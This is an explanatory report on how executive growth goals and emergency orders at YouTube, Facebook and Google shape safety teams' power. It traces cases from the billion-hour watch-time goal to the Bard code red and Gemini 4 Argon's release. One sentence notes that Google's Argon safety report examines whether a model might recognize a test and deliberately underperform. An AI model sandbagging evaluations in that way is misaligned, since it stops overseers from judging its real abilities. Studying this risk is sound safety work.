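# Growth and Safety Decisions at Large Technology Firms: How Executive Priorities Shape Safety Teams

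## How a company-wide goal reaches an engineering team

Large technology firms employ staff to prevent harm from the firms' own products. Facebook calls these groups integrity teams, while other firms use terms such as trust and safety, security, alignment or preparedness. "Safety team" is the general term for all of them. The chief executive sets goals for the whole company, usually for growth, and occasionally issues an emergency order to drop other work for one urgent aim. Those goals shape what engineers build, which changes reach users and how far a safety team may alter a product that makes money.

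In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found that negligence by Meta and Google's YouTube was a substantial factor in harm to a young woman who had used social media since childhood. Huamani (2026) reported in *YouTube appeals verdict, argues it isn’t a social media platform* that both companies filed notices of appeal in July.

Staff several levels below the chief executive settle most of a conflict between growth and safety in planning documents, experiments and launch meetings. The conflict rarely reaches the chief executive as a single question.

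### What safety teams do, and what they cannot do alone

In *How do Tech Companies Work*, a lecture for a Stanford course on trust and safety, Stamos (2026) divides the field into twelve functions. Policy staff write the rules on what users may post. Operations staff run daily content review, often through outside contractors. Engineers build software that detects violations at scale, data scientists estimate how much abuse the software misses, and investigators trace networks of abusers. At AI developers, red teams attack a model before release to find out what it will do wrong. *Building and Governing AI Systems* (2026) places this practice alongside the older functions. *Content Moderation Futures* (2025) cites an estimate by the profession's association that more than 100,000 people work in it worldwide.

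Many people on safety teams can remove a post or close an account, but a product team usually controls the formula that ranks a feed or the setting that starts the next video automatically. The product team's engineers write the code and its managers decide what ships, so a safety team that wants a different formula has to persuade them.

For *Minimum Viable Ethics* (2024), Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer interviewed 26 people who had worked on AI ethics at technology companies in the United States. These staff had much more control over finding and measuring problems than over fixing them. Fixes, unlike measurements, may disrupt a product team's plans by taking up its time or worsening its results. One scientist, brought in three months before a major launch, recalled being told, "It doesn't matter what you find or what you think." That company had well-defined ethics guidelines and release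 procedures. The interviews cover only the ethics staff's side of these negotiations, and AI ethics is related to content safety but separate from it. Some interviewees defended the arrangement. One thought product managers should decide, since a model must also benefit its users and be affordable to run.

Stamos also gives a financial reason for trust and safety's weak position. Many executives see it as a "cost center" because it disables advertisements, blocks accounts, slows development and reduces engagement.

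### From the chief executive's priority to a team's number

Google plans its work through objectives and key results, or OKRs. An objective states what a group wants to achieve, and key results are the measurable milestones toward it. Staff grade each key result from 0 to 1.0, as Google's *Set goals with OKRs* explains. The company's internal guidelines, which appear in What Matters' *Google's OKR Playbook*, separate commitments from aspirations. A team that scores below 1.0 on a commitment must explain the miss, while aspirations are expected to average 0.7.

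According to Tunguz, a former Google employee, the company's leaders set corporate OKRs, senior vice presidents broke these into goals for their divisions, and vice presidents, directors and team leads did the same, down to the individual engineer. Google's own guide describes a looser process, in which proposals also come from lower levels and a team's goals need to connect to only one company objective. Under either process, a product team often receives a growth metric, meaning a number that tracks use of the product, such as daily users, time spent or sessions (the number of times people open the app).

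YouTube's goal of one billion hours watched a day is the best-documented example, because the executives responsible for it described it in John Doerr's *Measure What Matters* (2018). Doerr, an early Google investor and board member, had introduced objectives and key results (OKRs) at Google.

In September 2011 Cristos Goodrow, who ran search and discovery at YouTube, sent its leaders an email with the subject line "Watch time, and only watch time." YouTube had until then used views as its metric. Goodrow asked colleagues to imagine a user who searches for how to tie a bow tie and could be shown either a one-minute video that teaches the knot or a ten-minute video that is full of jokes but may not teach it. Staff from Google Search would have put the short one first. Goodrow wanted the long one first because he believed that people who stay longer are happier. He won after six months, and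 in March 2012 YouTube rebuilt its recommendations around watch time, relying on his premise that time spent is a fair measure of satisfaction.

In November 2012 Shishir Mehrotra, who led the technical side of YouTube, announced the goal of a billion hours, a tenfold increase, at a leadership meeting. Efrati's *YouTube Revenue Lags Forecasts as Competition Mounts* attributes the decision to Salar Kamangar, then the chief executive, and his lieutenants. They chose the deadline, the end of 2016, just before Mehrotra went on stage. YouTube then set annual objectives and quarterly key results. One key result set percentage growth targets for the search team and the main app, and another called for more engagement from children and more hours of gaming video.

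Susan Wojcicki, who became chief executive in February 2014, kept the goal although YouTube was behind schedule. At the weekly staff meeting, managers began to put a name and a coloured progress bar beside each company goal, and Goodrow's name stood next to the billion hours for years. He had told Mehrotra that he would resign if they missed the deadline. Wojcicki called the goal "a religion at YouTube, to the exclusion of nearly all else" and worried that it could do damage if managed badly. Goodrow thought YouTube could not have met the deadline with three more goals of equal rank. He meant this as praise for her focus, but a safety goal of equal rank would also have been a distraction.

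Engineers at the end of this chain had little say over the target. At a conference in March 2017, someone asked Paul Covington, a co-author of Google's paper on the recommendation system, how engineers choose what to aim for. He answered, "Product tells us that we want to increase this metric," and said the engineers then increase it. Mark Bergen reported this exchange in *YouTube Executives Ignored Warnings, Letting Toxic Videos Run Rampant* (Bloomberg, 2019).

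### The test, the launch meeting and the aftermath

Once a team has a numerical goal, it judges proposed changes by A/B test. Engineers give a change to a randomly chosen group of users and compare them with users who didn't get it. Many teams also withhold a whole series of changes from a "holdout" group to measure their combined effect. *Accountability Infrastructure* (2023) describes holdouts as near-universal practice among product teams.

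Detecting a small effect requires very large test groups. By a common rule of thumb, detecting a difference *d* between two averages takes about 16*s*²/*d*² users in each group, where *s* is the standard deviation, a measure of how much users vary. If *s* is about as large as the average itself, detecting a 0.2% difference takes 16/0.002², or four million users in each group. YouTube had more than a billion users, and its engineers looked for gains as small as 0.2% of watch time. In 2016 alone they found about 150 such improvements, which at 0.2% each would compound to roughly 35%.

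For a team looking for small gains, a safety change that lowers its metric by half a percent is a large loss because it cancels the work of two or three successful projects. YouTube accepted a loss of this size when it stopped recommending tabloid-style videos, such as "World's Worst Parents", whose preview image showed a baby in a pot on a stove. Watch time was down by half a percent after three weeks, but the managers kept the change. After three months, watch time in the test group had recovered and then risen. Whoever chooses the length of a test may therefore also determine whether a safety change appears to help or hurt watch time.

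The results go to a launch meeting, or a chain of approvals, where managers decide whether to release the change to everyone. At the more mature companies that Ahlawat and colleagues studied, ethics reviews sat beside existing checks on privacy, security and accessibility. Some teams had built fairness measures into the A/B testing software so that engineers would see them next to the business results, but no one was obliged to act on them. Goodrow recalled that YouTube staff never did anything without measuring its effect on watch time. When a change might slow progress toward the goal, he said, they estimated by how much and then built internal consensus before going ahead, a step that other changes did not require.

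Staffing follows the same priorities. Google's guidelines require every group that must contribute to a project to list its contribution among its own OKRs, so a safety fix that needs the ranking team's engineers has to appear in that team's plan for the quarter. Ahlawat and colleagues found that ethics work outside a product team's goals was likely to be deprioritized repeatedly. The guidelines also count an objective without clear business value as a mistake, which is a poor fit for work that aims to prevent harm. Managers can expect all the staff they request for aspirational goals only if those goals are the company's highest priority after its committed ones.

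The link to performance reviews is less direct. Google says that OKRs are not employee evaluations, though they can serve as a summary of what a person worked on and contributed. An engineer who spent the quarter on a fix that lowered the team's metric would presumably find it harder to argue for a good review. Employees learn from many such outcomes how much safety seems to count against output, and researchers call this shared view safety climate. Senior staff's pay can also be tied to growth through shares. A plaintiff's lawyer told the Los Angeles jury that Goodrow's compensation rose with the company's share price, according to The Star's *YouTube exec says goal was viewer value not addiction* (2026).

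### Warnings at YouTube and the change of 2019

YouTube reached its goal of a billion hours of daily watch time in October 2016. Both while the company was pursuing the goal and afterward, some employees asked for changes to what the system recommended. Bergen spoke to more than twenty people who worked at YouTube or had recently left, and they described leaders as unable or unwilling to act on such warnings for fear of reducing engagement.

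The most specific account came from Yonatan Zunger, a Google privacy engineer who spoke under his own name. Before leaving in 2016, he proposed that YouTube keep videos that came close to breaking its rules on the site but stop recommending them. The proposal went to the head of YouTube policy and failed. In February 2018, after a video calling victims of the Parkland school shooting "crisis actors" had spread through the trending page, policy staff suggested limiting recommendations on that page to vetted news sources, but management refused. Bergen's informant did not know why, but noted that YouTube was then trying to increase viewing of news. A former employee said the trust and safety unit had fewer than 20 people at the end of 2017.

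A YouTube spokeswoman disputed that the company put engagement first. She pointed to viewer surveys, a "responsibility" measure used in recommendations since 2017, and the 10,000 people across Google who worked on content issues. That figure and the former employee's could both be accurate, since his or her count of fewer than 20 covered only the unit that oversaw policy.

In January 2019 YouTube adopted a policy very close to Zunger's idea, announcing that it would recommend fewer harmful misinformation videos and fewer "borderline" videos, which come close to breaking its rules. The change would begin in the United States and affect less than 1% of videos. By December the company had made more than 30 such changes. YouTube's *The Four Rs of Responsibility* (2019) reported that the time Americans spent watching this material through recommendations, on channels they did not subscribe to,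 fell by an average of 70% between January and a four-week period in September and October. The figure excludes other countries and channels that viewers subscribed to, and YouTube itself trained the systems that classify videos as borderline.

The timing fits the suspicion that the watch-time goal had delayed the fix, but does not prove it. Goodrow argued on YouTube's blog in 2021 that borderline videos are no more engaging than others on average and that many advertisers avoid them. If he is right, the company had little growth to lose in 2016, and the refusal needs another explanation. Bergen's sources offer two possible explanations: arguments about free speech, and legal advice that knowing about bad videos could weaken YouTube's protection from liability. Managers may also have feared a loss that nobody had measured. Top executives did not always put engagement first, either. In October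 2017, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, turned down Wojcicki's plan to pay video makers by engagement. Two people said he did so partly because the plan might feed viewers more of what they already believed, while a third attributed the decision to the plan's complexity.

### Three launch rules

A launch rule is the test, written or unwritten, that a change must pass before release. Under a veto rule, an unresolved safety problem stops a release no matter how much growth is at stake. Under a trade-off rule, managers weigh a safety gain against the resulting loss of growth. A cap rule permits safety work only while the resulting loss of growth or revenue stays below a limit. These labels are descriptive, and a firm may well use different rules for different harms.

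In a hypothetical example, a social network has one billion sessions and 30 million views of harmful posts a day. Its safety team tests a change that makes accounts with a record of abuse less prominent. Views of harmful posts fall by 20% and sessions fall by 0.3%. Across the network, that would mean 6 million fewer harmful views and 3 million fewer sessions a day.

Under a veto rule, lost sessions do not enter the decision. If reviewers find the harmful posts in a new version of the feed, the firm does not release that version until the fix is in place. The argument is then about whether a 20% cut resolves the problem, and a strict reviewer could hold the release for a stronger fix. However, if the harm comes from a feed that has been running for years, there is no release to block, so the rule has no effect unless the firm also applies it to existing products.

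A trade-off rule needs to state how many sessions the company will give up to avoid one harmful view. This change loses one session for every two harmful views avoided, so managers who think avoiding a harmful view is worth more than half a session will ship it, and others will not. If nobody has written the number down, the decision may depend on who attends the meeting and how far the company is behind its growth goal that quarter.

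Now suppose a launch may reduce sessions by at most 0.1%, or 1 million a day. The change reduces them by three times that, so it fails, and it would fail even if it removed 90% of harmful views. The team therefore weakens it, for instance by applying it to only a third of the accounts. If both effects shrink in proportion, sessions fall by 0.1% and harmful views by about 6.7%, or 2 million a day instead of 6 million. A careful team could start with the worst accounts and perhaps reach 10% for the same loss of sessions. The weaker version passes, and the launch record may not include the stronger one.

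The cap's effect also depends on whether it applies to each change or to the year's total. If it applies to each change, the team can release the original fix in three slices. Under a yearly cap, the first slice reaches the limit, leaving no room for the next safety project. YouTube's demotion of tabloid videos would have failed a 0.1% cap at three weeks, and the company would not have seen the later recovery.

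### Where the evidence comes from

Outsiders learn about such decisions from leaks, court records, testimony and the companies' own accounts. People who leak usually object to something, and readers can't judge what anonymous sources were in a position to know. Most of Bergen's sources stayed anonymous for fear of retaliation. A leak can also show that a warning existed without showing that it reached executives. For example, around early 2018 a YouTube employee grouped "alt-right" videos into a hypothetical category and found that its engagement matched that of music, sports and gaming, but a person familiar with the executive team did not recall seeing the exercise.

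Lawsuits force companies to hand over documents that they would never have published. The Markup's *‘We’re basically pushers’* (2026) describes two California cases that made embarrassing documents public. But plaintiffs' lawyers choose the passages that help their client, and a damning line from one employee may have been a minority view. Settlements also limit how many documents become public. In *YouTube Settles Bellwether Social Media Harm Suit Ahead of California Trial*, Patton (2026) reported that YouTube reached a confidential settlement a month before a scheduled Los Angeles trial.

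Testimony carries some weight because witnesses can be punished for lying under oath, but they answer only what the lawyers ask, often years later and with an interest in the outcome. In February 2026 Goodrow told the Los Angeles jury that "YouTube is not designed to maximise time," though his 2011 email had proposed almost exactly that goal of maximising time. Both statements can be true, since YouTube added satisfaction surveys in between, but the testimony is poor evidence about 2012.

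Company accounts contain measurements that nobody else has, and the company picks which ones to publish. Doerr wrote his book to recommend OKRs, so its praise for the billion-hour goal is weak evidence. Its remarks about a religion and about measuring everything against watch time are more persuasive because the speakers saw no harm in making them. In the book, Goodrow admitted the half-percent loss from demoting tabloid videos, but in his 2021 post, apparently about the same change, he reported only that watch time rose by 0.5% over two and a half months.

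## Emergency orders at Facebook and Google, 2010 to 2023

YouTube's billion-hour target ran for four years and reached engineers through annual objectives and quarterly plans, while an emergency order can change what people work on within hours. Facebook called such an order a lockdown, and Google called it a code red, a term OpenAI's chief executive adopted in December 2025.

Reporters and former employees have described three lockdowns at Facebook and one code red at Google in enough detail to follow each from its trigger to its aftermath. In all four cases the chief executive was responding to a competitor.

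### The lockdowns of 2010 and 2011

The word dates from Facebook's first years. VentureBeat quoted an anecdote from David Kirkpatrick's history of the company in which chief executive Mark Zuckerberg pounded a table and said nobody could leave it until the job was done.

In the summer of 2010 rumours spread that Google was building a rival social network called Google Me, and Google bought Slide, a maker of social apps. A source close to Facebook's plans told VentureBeat that Zuckerberg had responded with a 60-day lockdown. The office would open at weekends while staff rebuilt Photos, Groups and Events before Google could launch. A spokesman declined to discuss "rumors", but Zuckerberg later confirmed the lockdown.

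Zuckerberg presented the results in early October. 404 Tech Support's *Facebook Announces Groups and Other Upcoming Features* (2010) described the lockdown as 60 productive days in which development teams wrapped up projects, so the order seems to have sped up unfinished work more than it moved people onto new projects. Adweek's *Live Blogging Facebook's Lockdown Products Launch* lists the new Groups alongside a tool for downloading all of one's own data and controls over what outside apps could see. Zuckerberg also told the audience that Facebook had cut spam, changed its policies on games and pressed users to prove that their names were real. It is unclear whether these changes were part of the lockdown or only happened in the same months. Either way, some of what Facebook produced in the 60 days gave users more protection. The coverage described the products but not how Facebook had reviewed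 them.

Google launched its network, by then called Google+, in June 2011. García Martínez (2016), then a product manager on Facebook's advertising team, described the response he saw there in *Zuckerberg Unbound*, a memoir excerpt published in Vanity Fair. At 1:45 p.m. on the day of the launch, an email told employees to gather at Zuckerberg's glass-walled room, under a neon sign that read "Lockdown". Zuckerberg told them that whatever one company gained, the other would now lose. He finished with Cato the Elder's line that Carthage must be destroyed, and posters of the line went up around the campus.

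The instruction was mostly about quality. Although the company's motto was "done is better than perfect", Zuckerberg asked for better reliability, performance and user experience. Teams that built features for users became more careful about changing code. The advertising team could contribute little, but its members came in at weekends too, and García Martínez recalled that nobody dared to release an aggressive new advertising product. Facebook was therefore somewhat less hasty than usual. García Martínez mentions no safety review and no harm that needed repair afterwards.

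Google+ failed, but the lockdown may not have been the reason. García Martínez wrote that Google inflated its user figures by counting anyone who had clicked a Google+ button anywhere, while few people actually posted. He also concluded that Facebook's existing network made it almost impossible to displace. If so, Facebook might well have won without the lockdown. His memoir appeared five years later and uses military metaphors, but he heard the speech, and he seems unlikely to have invented its emphasis on quality, which doesn't fit a story about war. TNW's *Mark Zuckerberg reportedly put Facebook on ‘lockdown’ the day Google+ launched* (2016) called this the first and only lockdown, but García Martínez wrote only that it was the first and only one during his time at Facebook.

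Google's executives also put pressure on their staff. Facebook employees heard second-hand, through press leaks and former colleagues at Google, that Vic Gundotra, the executive in charge of Google+, had set out to launch it within 100 days. Google then reportedly ranked its other products by how much they contributed to its social plans. Facebook employees also heard that Larry Page, Google's co-founder, had told doubters in January 2012 that they should probably work somewhere else.

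### Two months to build live video

Zuckerberg kept ordering lockdowns after Facebook went public, as he acknowledged at an event described in HotHardware's *Zuckerberg Still Orders Company Lockdowns At Facebook To Keep Employees On Task*. The best-documented one began in February 2016. Facebook was losing younger users to live video products such as Snapchat, according to Cynopsis, a trade newsletter summarizing a *Wall Street Journal* investigation.

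Near the end of a product meeting, Zuckerberg made a snap decision to move more than 100 employees from other projects to live video. They learned of the change when they came to work one Thursday. They worked around the clock for two months so that more than a billion people could broadcast from their phones, and Facebook launched the service worldwide in April. This account comes from the Benton Institute's *Facebook, Rushing Into Live Video, Wasn’t Ready for Its Dark Side*, another summary of the *Journal*'s report. The summary does not name the projects that lost staff, so it is unclear whether any of them concerned safety.

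Facebook already offered live video as a limited feature before the lockdown made it a central product. The company had let celebrities broadcast in 2015 and had extended the feature to other users within a few months, as Bloomberg Gadfly's *Facebook Failed to Hit Pause on Opening Portal to Wicked* (2017) recounts.

Facebook's biggest open question at launch was when to take down videos of violence. Two broadcasts in July 2016 showed how hard this was to decide. In Minnesota, Diamond Reynolds streamed the aftermath after a police officer shot her fiancé, Philando Castile. The video disappeared for a while, which Facebook blamed on a "technical glitch", then returned with a content warning. The next day, a live broadcast from Dallas showed a gunman's attack that killed five police officers. CBS News' *Violence on Facebook Live presents censorship dilemma* reports that both videos at first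 went out unedited.

A rule that removed all violence would have deleted Reynolds's video. Prosecutors later charged the officer, and the legal director of the American Civil Liberties Union's Minnesota chapter said the video "absolutely had an impact" on that decision, according to VICE's *Facebook Live has a big problem*. But keeping newsworthy violence online would require someone to judge what was newsworthy during the broadcast. By January 2017, Facebook had a team on call at all hours to answer reports from users, and staff also monitored broadcasts that became popular enough, even if nobody had reported them. That month, four people in Chicago beat a mentally disabled man on a live broadcast, and the video stayed up for roughly half an hour.

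An unnamed source told the *Journal* that during planning Facebook "didn't grasp the gravity of the medium". Facebook replied that it had thought "long and hard" about potential abuses. Both may be right, since people can discuss a danger at length and still launch without a rule for handling it. Zuckerberg's open letter of February 2017 somewhat supports the source's account. He conceded that the past year's issues had been too complex for Facebook's existing processes for governing its community, and he referred to its handling of newsworthy videos.

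Facebook launched some products more slowly than live video. Shira Ovide, the Bloomberg Gadfly columnist, compared live video with the commercials Facebook put in the middle of videos. Facebook began testing those commercials in 2016 with a handful of selected companies, and in April 2017 its executives still described them as being in "early testing", even though a bad commercial would probably do no worse than annoy a viewer or marketer. Ovide's comparison doesn't prove that a similar trial would have made live video safe.

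Facebook made its main fix a year after launching live streaming worldwide. In April 2017 a man in Cleveland killed a stranger, Robert Godwin Sr., and the video stayed on Facebook for about two hours. Another violent video, from Thailand, stayed up for 24 hours. In May Zuckerberg announced that Facebook would make videos easier to report and hire 3,000 more people to review content over the following year, on top of the existing 4,500. A *Journal* article on the Benton Institute's page *Deepa Seetharaman*, which collects that reporter's work, points out that the plan dealt with how long Facebook took to remove a video. It did not stop people from broadcasting one, and Facebook did not scale back its live-streaming tools.

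Adding reviewers took much more labor than building live video. A hundred people working for two months is about 17 person-years, or perhaps double that at lockdown hours. The new reviewers would supply 3,000 person-years annually. Reviewers usually cost less than engineers, and only part of their cost belongs to live video because they checked all kinds of posts. Even a small part would exceed the cost of building live video.

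Live video also brought Facebook less than it had hoped. The violence alarmed some advertisers, and some publishers were unimpressed by their audiences. Marketing Dive cited a later *Journal* report that Facebook was giving the feature less prominence, partly because of extreme content. But in March 2019 a gunman in New Zealand streamed a massacre on Facebook, and Nieman Lab's *After New Zealand, is it time for Facebook Live to be shut* (2019) held the company to Zuckerberg's 2017 promise to do all it could to prevent such tragedies.

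### What the counts of violent broadcasts measure

The *Journal* counted at least 50 acts of violence on Facebook Live by March 2017, including murders, suicides and the Chicago beating, and more than 60 by late April. In June, BuzzFeed News published a separate count of at least 45 cases since December 2015. *Facebook Live Has Been Used to Stream Nearly 50 Acts of Violence* (Reisinger, 2017) compared the two counts. *The dark future of mediatization* (Carrigan, 2017) quotes BuzzFeed's list of the kinds of violence it counted, which included shootings, rapes, child abuse and attempted suicides.

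BuzzFeed's count covered three more months than the *Journal*'s first count but was lower, so the two newsrooms must have searched differently or used different criteria. Both totals are minimums, because reporters can find only what someone has noticed. BuzzFeed also began counting two months before the lockdown, when some people could already broadcast, so its total isn't purely a result of the rush. Even a famous case can be hard to classify. Early reports said that Godwin's killer had streamed the murder live, but Facebook later clarified that he had uploaded a recording.

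The additional reviewers are unlikely to explain why BuzzFeed found nine violent broadcasts in April 2017 and only three in May, although Reisinger suggested they might already have helped. Zuckerberg announced the hiring in May and spread it over a year. Reviewers act after a broadcast has begun, so they shorten violent videos more than they reduce the number of them. The counts are also small. If 12 incidents fell at random across two equally dangerous months, a split at least as uneven as nine to three would occur about 15% of the time.

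Neither count measures what a slower launch would have prevented. Nobody published the number of ordinary broadcasts over the same months, so the totals do not give a rate. Some of the people in these videos would have committed the same violence with no camera running, and others could have used another service. VICE describes a killing on Periscope, Twitter's live video service, in February 2016, and a man who attacked his girlfriend during a broadcast on Twitch, a site for streaming video games, that May. But some academics have suggested that live video emboldens people who want attention. If so, the product may have caused a few of the crimes it showed.

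A slower launch might have given Facebook time to settle on a rule and train a team, which could have changed how long such videos stayed up and how consistently Facebook treated them. If Facebook had released live video country by country, with long gaps, it could also have compared places with and without the feature. It went from a limited release to a worldwide one in only a few months, which left little time to learn from such comparisons.

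### Google's code red and the launch of Bard

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Google had a comparable chatbot, LaMDA, but had offered it only to a small number of people. Employees later told Bloomberg that caution had held the company back (*Google's rush to win in AI led to ethical lapses, employees say*, reprinted in The Star, 2023). ChatGPT looked like a new way to search for information, and search was a $149 billion business. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, declared a code red.

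The fullest account of the order is a *New York Times* report of January 2023, which the Deccan Herald reprinted. The report draws on a slide presentation and two people who knew the plans. Google planned to unveil more than 20 products that year and demonstrate a version of its search engine with chatbot features. Pichai invited the founders, Page and Sergey Brin, to review the company's AI strategy, although they had left their daily roles in 2019. The order upended existing plans, but the report doesn't list which projects it displaced or how many people moved. In January 2023, Google's parent company, Alphabet, also said it would cut about 12,000 jobs, and Pichai told staff that the cuts would match people to the highest priorities.

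Google kept safety review in place under the code red but changed how it worked. Less than two weeks after ChatGPT's debut, a council of executives that included the head of research and the chief legal officer met to go through products planned for May. Pichai tried to speed up approvals. According to the presentation, Google used a fast track called the "Green Lane" to push the staff who check that technology is fair and ethical to approve AI products more quickly. Google would also find ways for the teams developing AI to review their own work, and it would "recalibrate" the level of risk it was willing to take.

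The slides set a higher standard for the chatbot in search than for other products. For the chatbot, the priorities were getting facts right, ensuring safety and getting rid of misinformation. For other products, Google would try to curb hate, danger and misinformation, for example by blocking certain words, but did not expect to prevent them. "Curb" sounds more like a trade-off rule than a veto, though the slides set no limit on acceptable harm. They listed copyright, privacy and antitrust as the primary risks, all of which could lead to lawsuits against Google. A Google spokesperson, Lily Lin, said that the company continued to test its AI internally "to make sure it's helpful and safe".

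Google released Bard, its answer to ChatGPT, to the public in March 2023. Shortly before, it had asked employees to try the chatbot. One called it "a pathological liar". Another wrote that Bard regularly gave advice on landing a plane that would lead to a crash, and a third found its answers on scuba diving likely to cause serious injury or death. In February an employee had posted a note titled "Bard is worse than useless: please do not launch." Google launched it anyway, according to Insurance Journal's *Google’s Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023), another reprint of Bloomberg's report. Eighteen workers told Bloomberg that Google was giving less priority to its ethical commitments as it raced to keep up.

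Bloomberg had screenshots of the internal discussion, so there is little doubt that Google's staff gave these warnings. The few alarming answers they reported do not establish an error rate, since the tests were meant to find faults. The comments also do not show what Google fixed between the tests and the launch. Still, bad instructions for landing a plane are a more serious fault than a dull answer, and a launch a few weeks after such a warning suggests that Google did not treat unresolved errors of this sort as a reason to block it.

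Pichai later gave the critics some support. Goldman (2025), in *Sam Altman declares ‘Code Red’ as Google’s Gemini surges*, quotes him on the period before ChatGPT's release. He said Google's chatbot had not reached a level at which people would have accepted Google releasing it, and "it still had a lot of issues". But he also thought that in a different world Google would probably have launched its chatbot a few months later. If he meant a few months after ChatGPT appeared, the launch would have come at about the time Bard came out, and the code red would have changed the date less than its reputation suggests. It may have had more effect on how ready the product had to be before Google would release it.

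The problems continued after the first rush. Google released its first Gemini models in December 2023, and after a backlash over ahistorical images and inaccurate text, it admitted that it had "missed the mark". AI Overviews, the Gemini-generated summaries in Google's search results, gave some users advice to eat glue and rocks. These errors came a year or more after the code red, so haste in the first weeks can't fully explain them, and language models also produce false statements when their developers aren't rushed.

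### Whether review now comes before release at Google

By late 2025 Google was confident enough to release its Gemini 3 model across much of its product line on the first day, including what it called its fastest deployment ever into search. It took a different course in autumn 2026 with Gemini 4 Argon, a model that can find serious software flaws and patch them without human help.

*Google says Gemini 4 Argon can find and patch critical software flaws* (Zorz, 2026) reported on 1 October that Google was giving Argon to a group of trusted cyber defenders, through its Fairwind Program, before developers, businesses and consumers. Internal and external red teams had tested the safeguards against cyberattacks and against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse. Google was also taking part in the United States government's voluntary process for giving officials access to models before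 release. It was still adjusting the guardrails in response to early testers, and the defenders received a version with no cyber guardrails.

*Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced the broad release on 13 October, after a wait of less than two weeks. Two hours later, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) set out Google's approach to the model's safety and security.

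Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) assesses the model against critical capability levels, Google's thresholds for abilities that could cause severe harm without extra safeguards. Outside testers examined the risks of chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. The report also considers whether a model might recognize a test and deliberately underperform.

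Google says it reviewed Argon before its broad release and that some of the review involved people outside the company. This was a clear change from Bard, whose best-known tests were trials by employees shortly before launch.

However, the public could not read the safety post until Argon was on sale, so outsiders had no chance to object beforehand. Google tested the model before release, but because it judged Argon fit to launch, the release doesn't show whether a bad test result would have triggered a veto. The release is also weak evidence of how Google would behave in another code red, because Google had planned it in stages from the start, even though competition in 2026 was intense.

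### What an emergency order changes

Once another team includes a safety fix in its quarterly plan, the safety team can cite that plan when asking for the work. An emergency order can cancel the plan halfway through the quarter. When Zuckerberg took more than 100 people off their projects in 2016, anyone who was counting on their help lost it without a chance to argue.

The order also gives the team a launch date, so the team measures the downside of safety work in lost days instead of lost sessions. Suppose that writing and testing rules for violent live video would have taken six weeks. That would have lengthened a two-month schedule by about 70%, which everyone on the project could see. Nobody could have measured the benefit, because the product had no users yet. A manager who would give up 0.3% of sessions for a measured drop in harm may still refuse a six-week delay when the drop in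 harm can't be measured.

An ordinary growth goal usually does not change the review process, even if it gives an unfavourable review more serious consequences. Google's code red did change the process, adding a faster track and allowing more risk. A safety team can cite the rules against a single bad decision, but resisting the new rules is harder because it means objecting to the chief executive's order.

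Urgency alone does not explain these outcomes. The 2011 lockdown was as urgent as the others, but it made engineers more careful because Zuckerberg had asked for quality. The 2010 lockdown mostly improved products that Facebook already had. Reports of unsettled safety problems followed the two orders that called for a new kind of product in a hurry, which were for live video and Bard. Four cases are too few to tell whether the deadlines caused these problems, since new products bring new dangers on any schedule, and journalists are more likely to investigate a rushed launch after something has gone wrong.

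Repair happens after the emergency ends, when safety work must again compete for engineers. This may help explain why Facebook's largest remedy for live video was to hire reviewers. They could take down a broadcast without changing how live video worked, so the plan cost Facebook a great deal of money but required little work from the team that had built the product.

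## Facebook's News Feed and its integrity team, 2017 to 2021

In November 2017, while Congress was questioning Facebook about Russian interference in the 2016 presidential election, Mark Zuckerberg told investors that safety would come before profit. He said in the company's earnings release, "We're investing so much in security that it will impact our profitability." On the call with analysts, he said he was "dead serious" and had directed his teams to make the investment (VentureBeat, 2017).

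According to The Independent, Facebook told senators that 20,000 people, some of them contractors, would be working on safety and security by the end of 2018, twice as many as before. In her 2018 *Opening Statement to Congress*, Sandberg, then Facebook's chief operating officer, said the total had passed 20,000. By September 2021, according to company figures reported by GigaLaw, Facebook had 40,000 people working in this area and had spent more than $13 billion on it since 2016.

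Facebook could afford to spend $13 billion over about five years, or between $2 billion and $3 billion a year. In the release that carried Zuckerberg's warning, Facebook (2017) reported net income of $4.7 billion for July to September, 79% more than in the same months of 2016. Its revenue in 2020 was $86 billion.

### What the new staff could change

More staff could review more posts, but they did not control News Feed, the personalised scroll where Facebook's users spent most of their time. Horwitz and Seetharaman of the *Wall Street Journal* reported in *Facebook Executives Shut Down Efforts to Make the Site Less Divisive* (2020) that the integrity teams, which Facebook created in 2017, needed approval for every significant change they proposed to its ranking. Engineering managers and the policy, legal, marketing and public relations departments all had to agree, and if the departments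 could not, Zuckerberg decided. Employees called the process "Eat Your Veggies". Lindsey Shepard, a product-marketing director who helped set it up, thought it a reasonable check on engineers who might let their politics influence the platform.

Someone who liked, shared or commented on 1,500 posts had far more influence over the News Feed ranking than someone who did so with 15, and the most active accounts were unusually partisan and sometimes looked like bots. Carlos Gomez Uribe, who led the News Feed integrity team from January 2017, backed a change called "Sparing Sharing" that would have reduced the spread of posts these accounts favoured. Joel Kaplan, the policy chief, objected, and later said he had worried about publishers that happened to have enthusiastic followings. Zuckerberg heard both sides in a short meeting and told them to go ahead with the change but cut its weighting by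 80%. People briefed on the meeting said he also asked them not to bring him anything like it again.

None of the reported arguments against Sparing Sharing was about lost growth. Clickbait and false news came disproportionately from the American right, so measures against them affected conservative publishers more, and conservatives were already accusing Facebook of bias. Uribe, who left within the year, blamed the executives' narrow focus on American politics. In September 2018, ten months after Zuckerberg's promise to investors, managers told News Feed staff that priorities were moving "away from societal good to individual value".

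### The goal of 2018

On 11 January 2018 Zuckerberg announced that he was changing the goal of Facebook's product managers from helping people find relevant content to helping them interact with friends and family. News Feed would show fewer posts from publishers and brands, according to Reuters' *Mark Zuckerberg Promises to Make Your Facebook Feed ‘More Meaningful’* (2018). Zuckerberg cited research that passively watching videos was worse for well-being than talking to people, and he expected the time people spent on Facebook to fall. Soon afterwards, according to Nieman Lab, he said Facebook had made changes that reduced this time by roughly 50 million hours a day, which is about two minutes per daily user.

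Facebook had another reason, which it publicised less: it feared that people might eventually stop using it altogether. This reason appears in documents that Frances Haugen, a former member of its Civic Integrity team, copied before she left in May 2021. Her lawyers gave them to the Securities and Exchange Commission and, in redacted form, to Congress. Hagey and Horwitz used them in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* to show that comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017. Users had also been writing fewer original posts for years, and nothing Facebook tried had stopped the decline.

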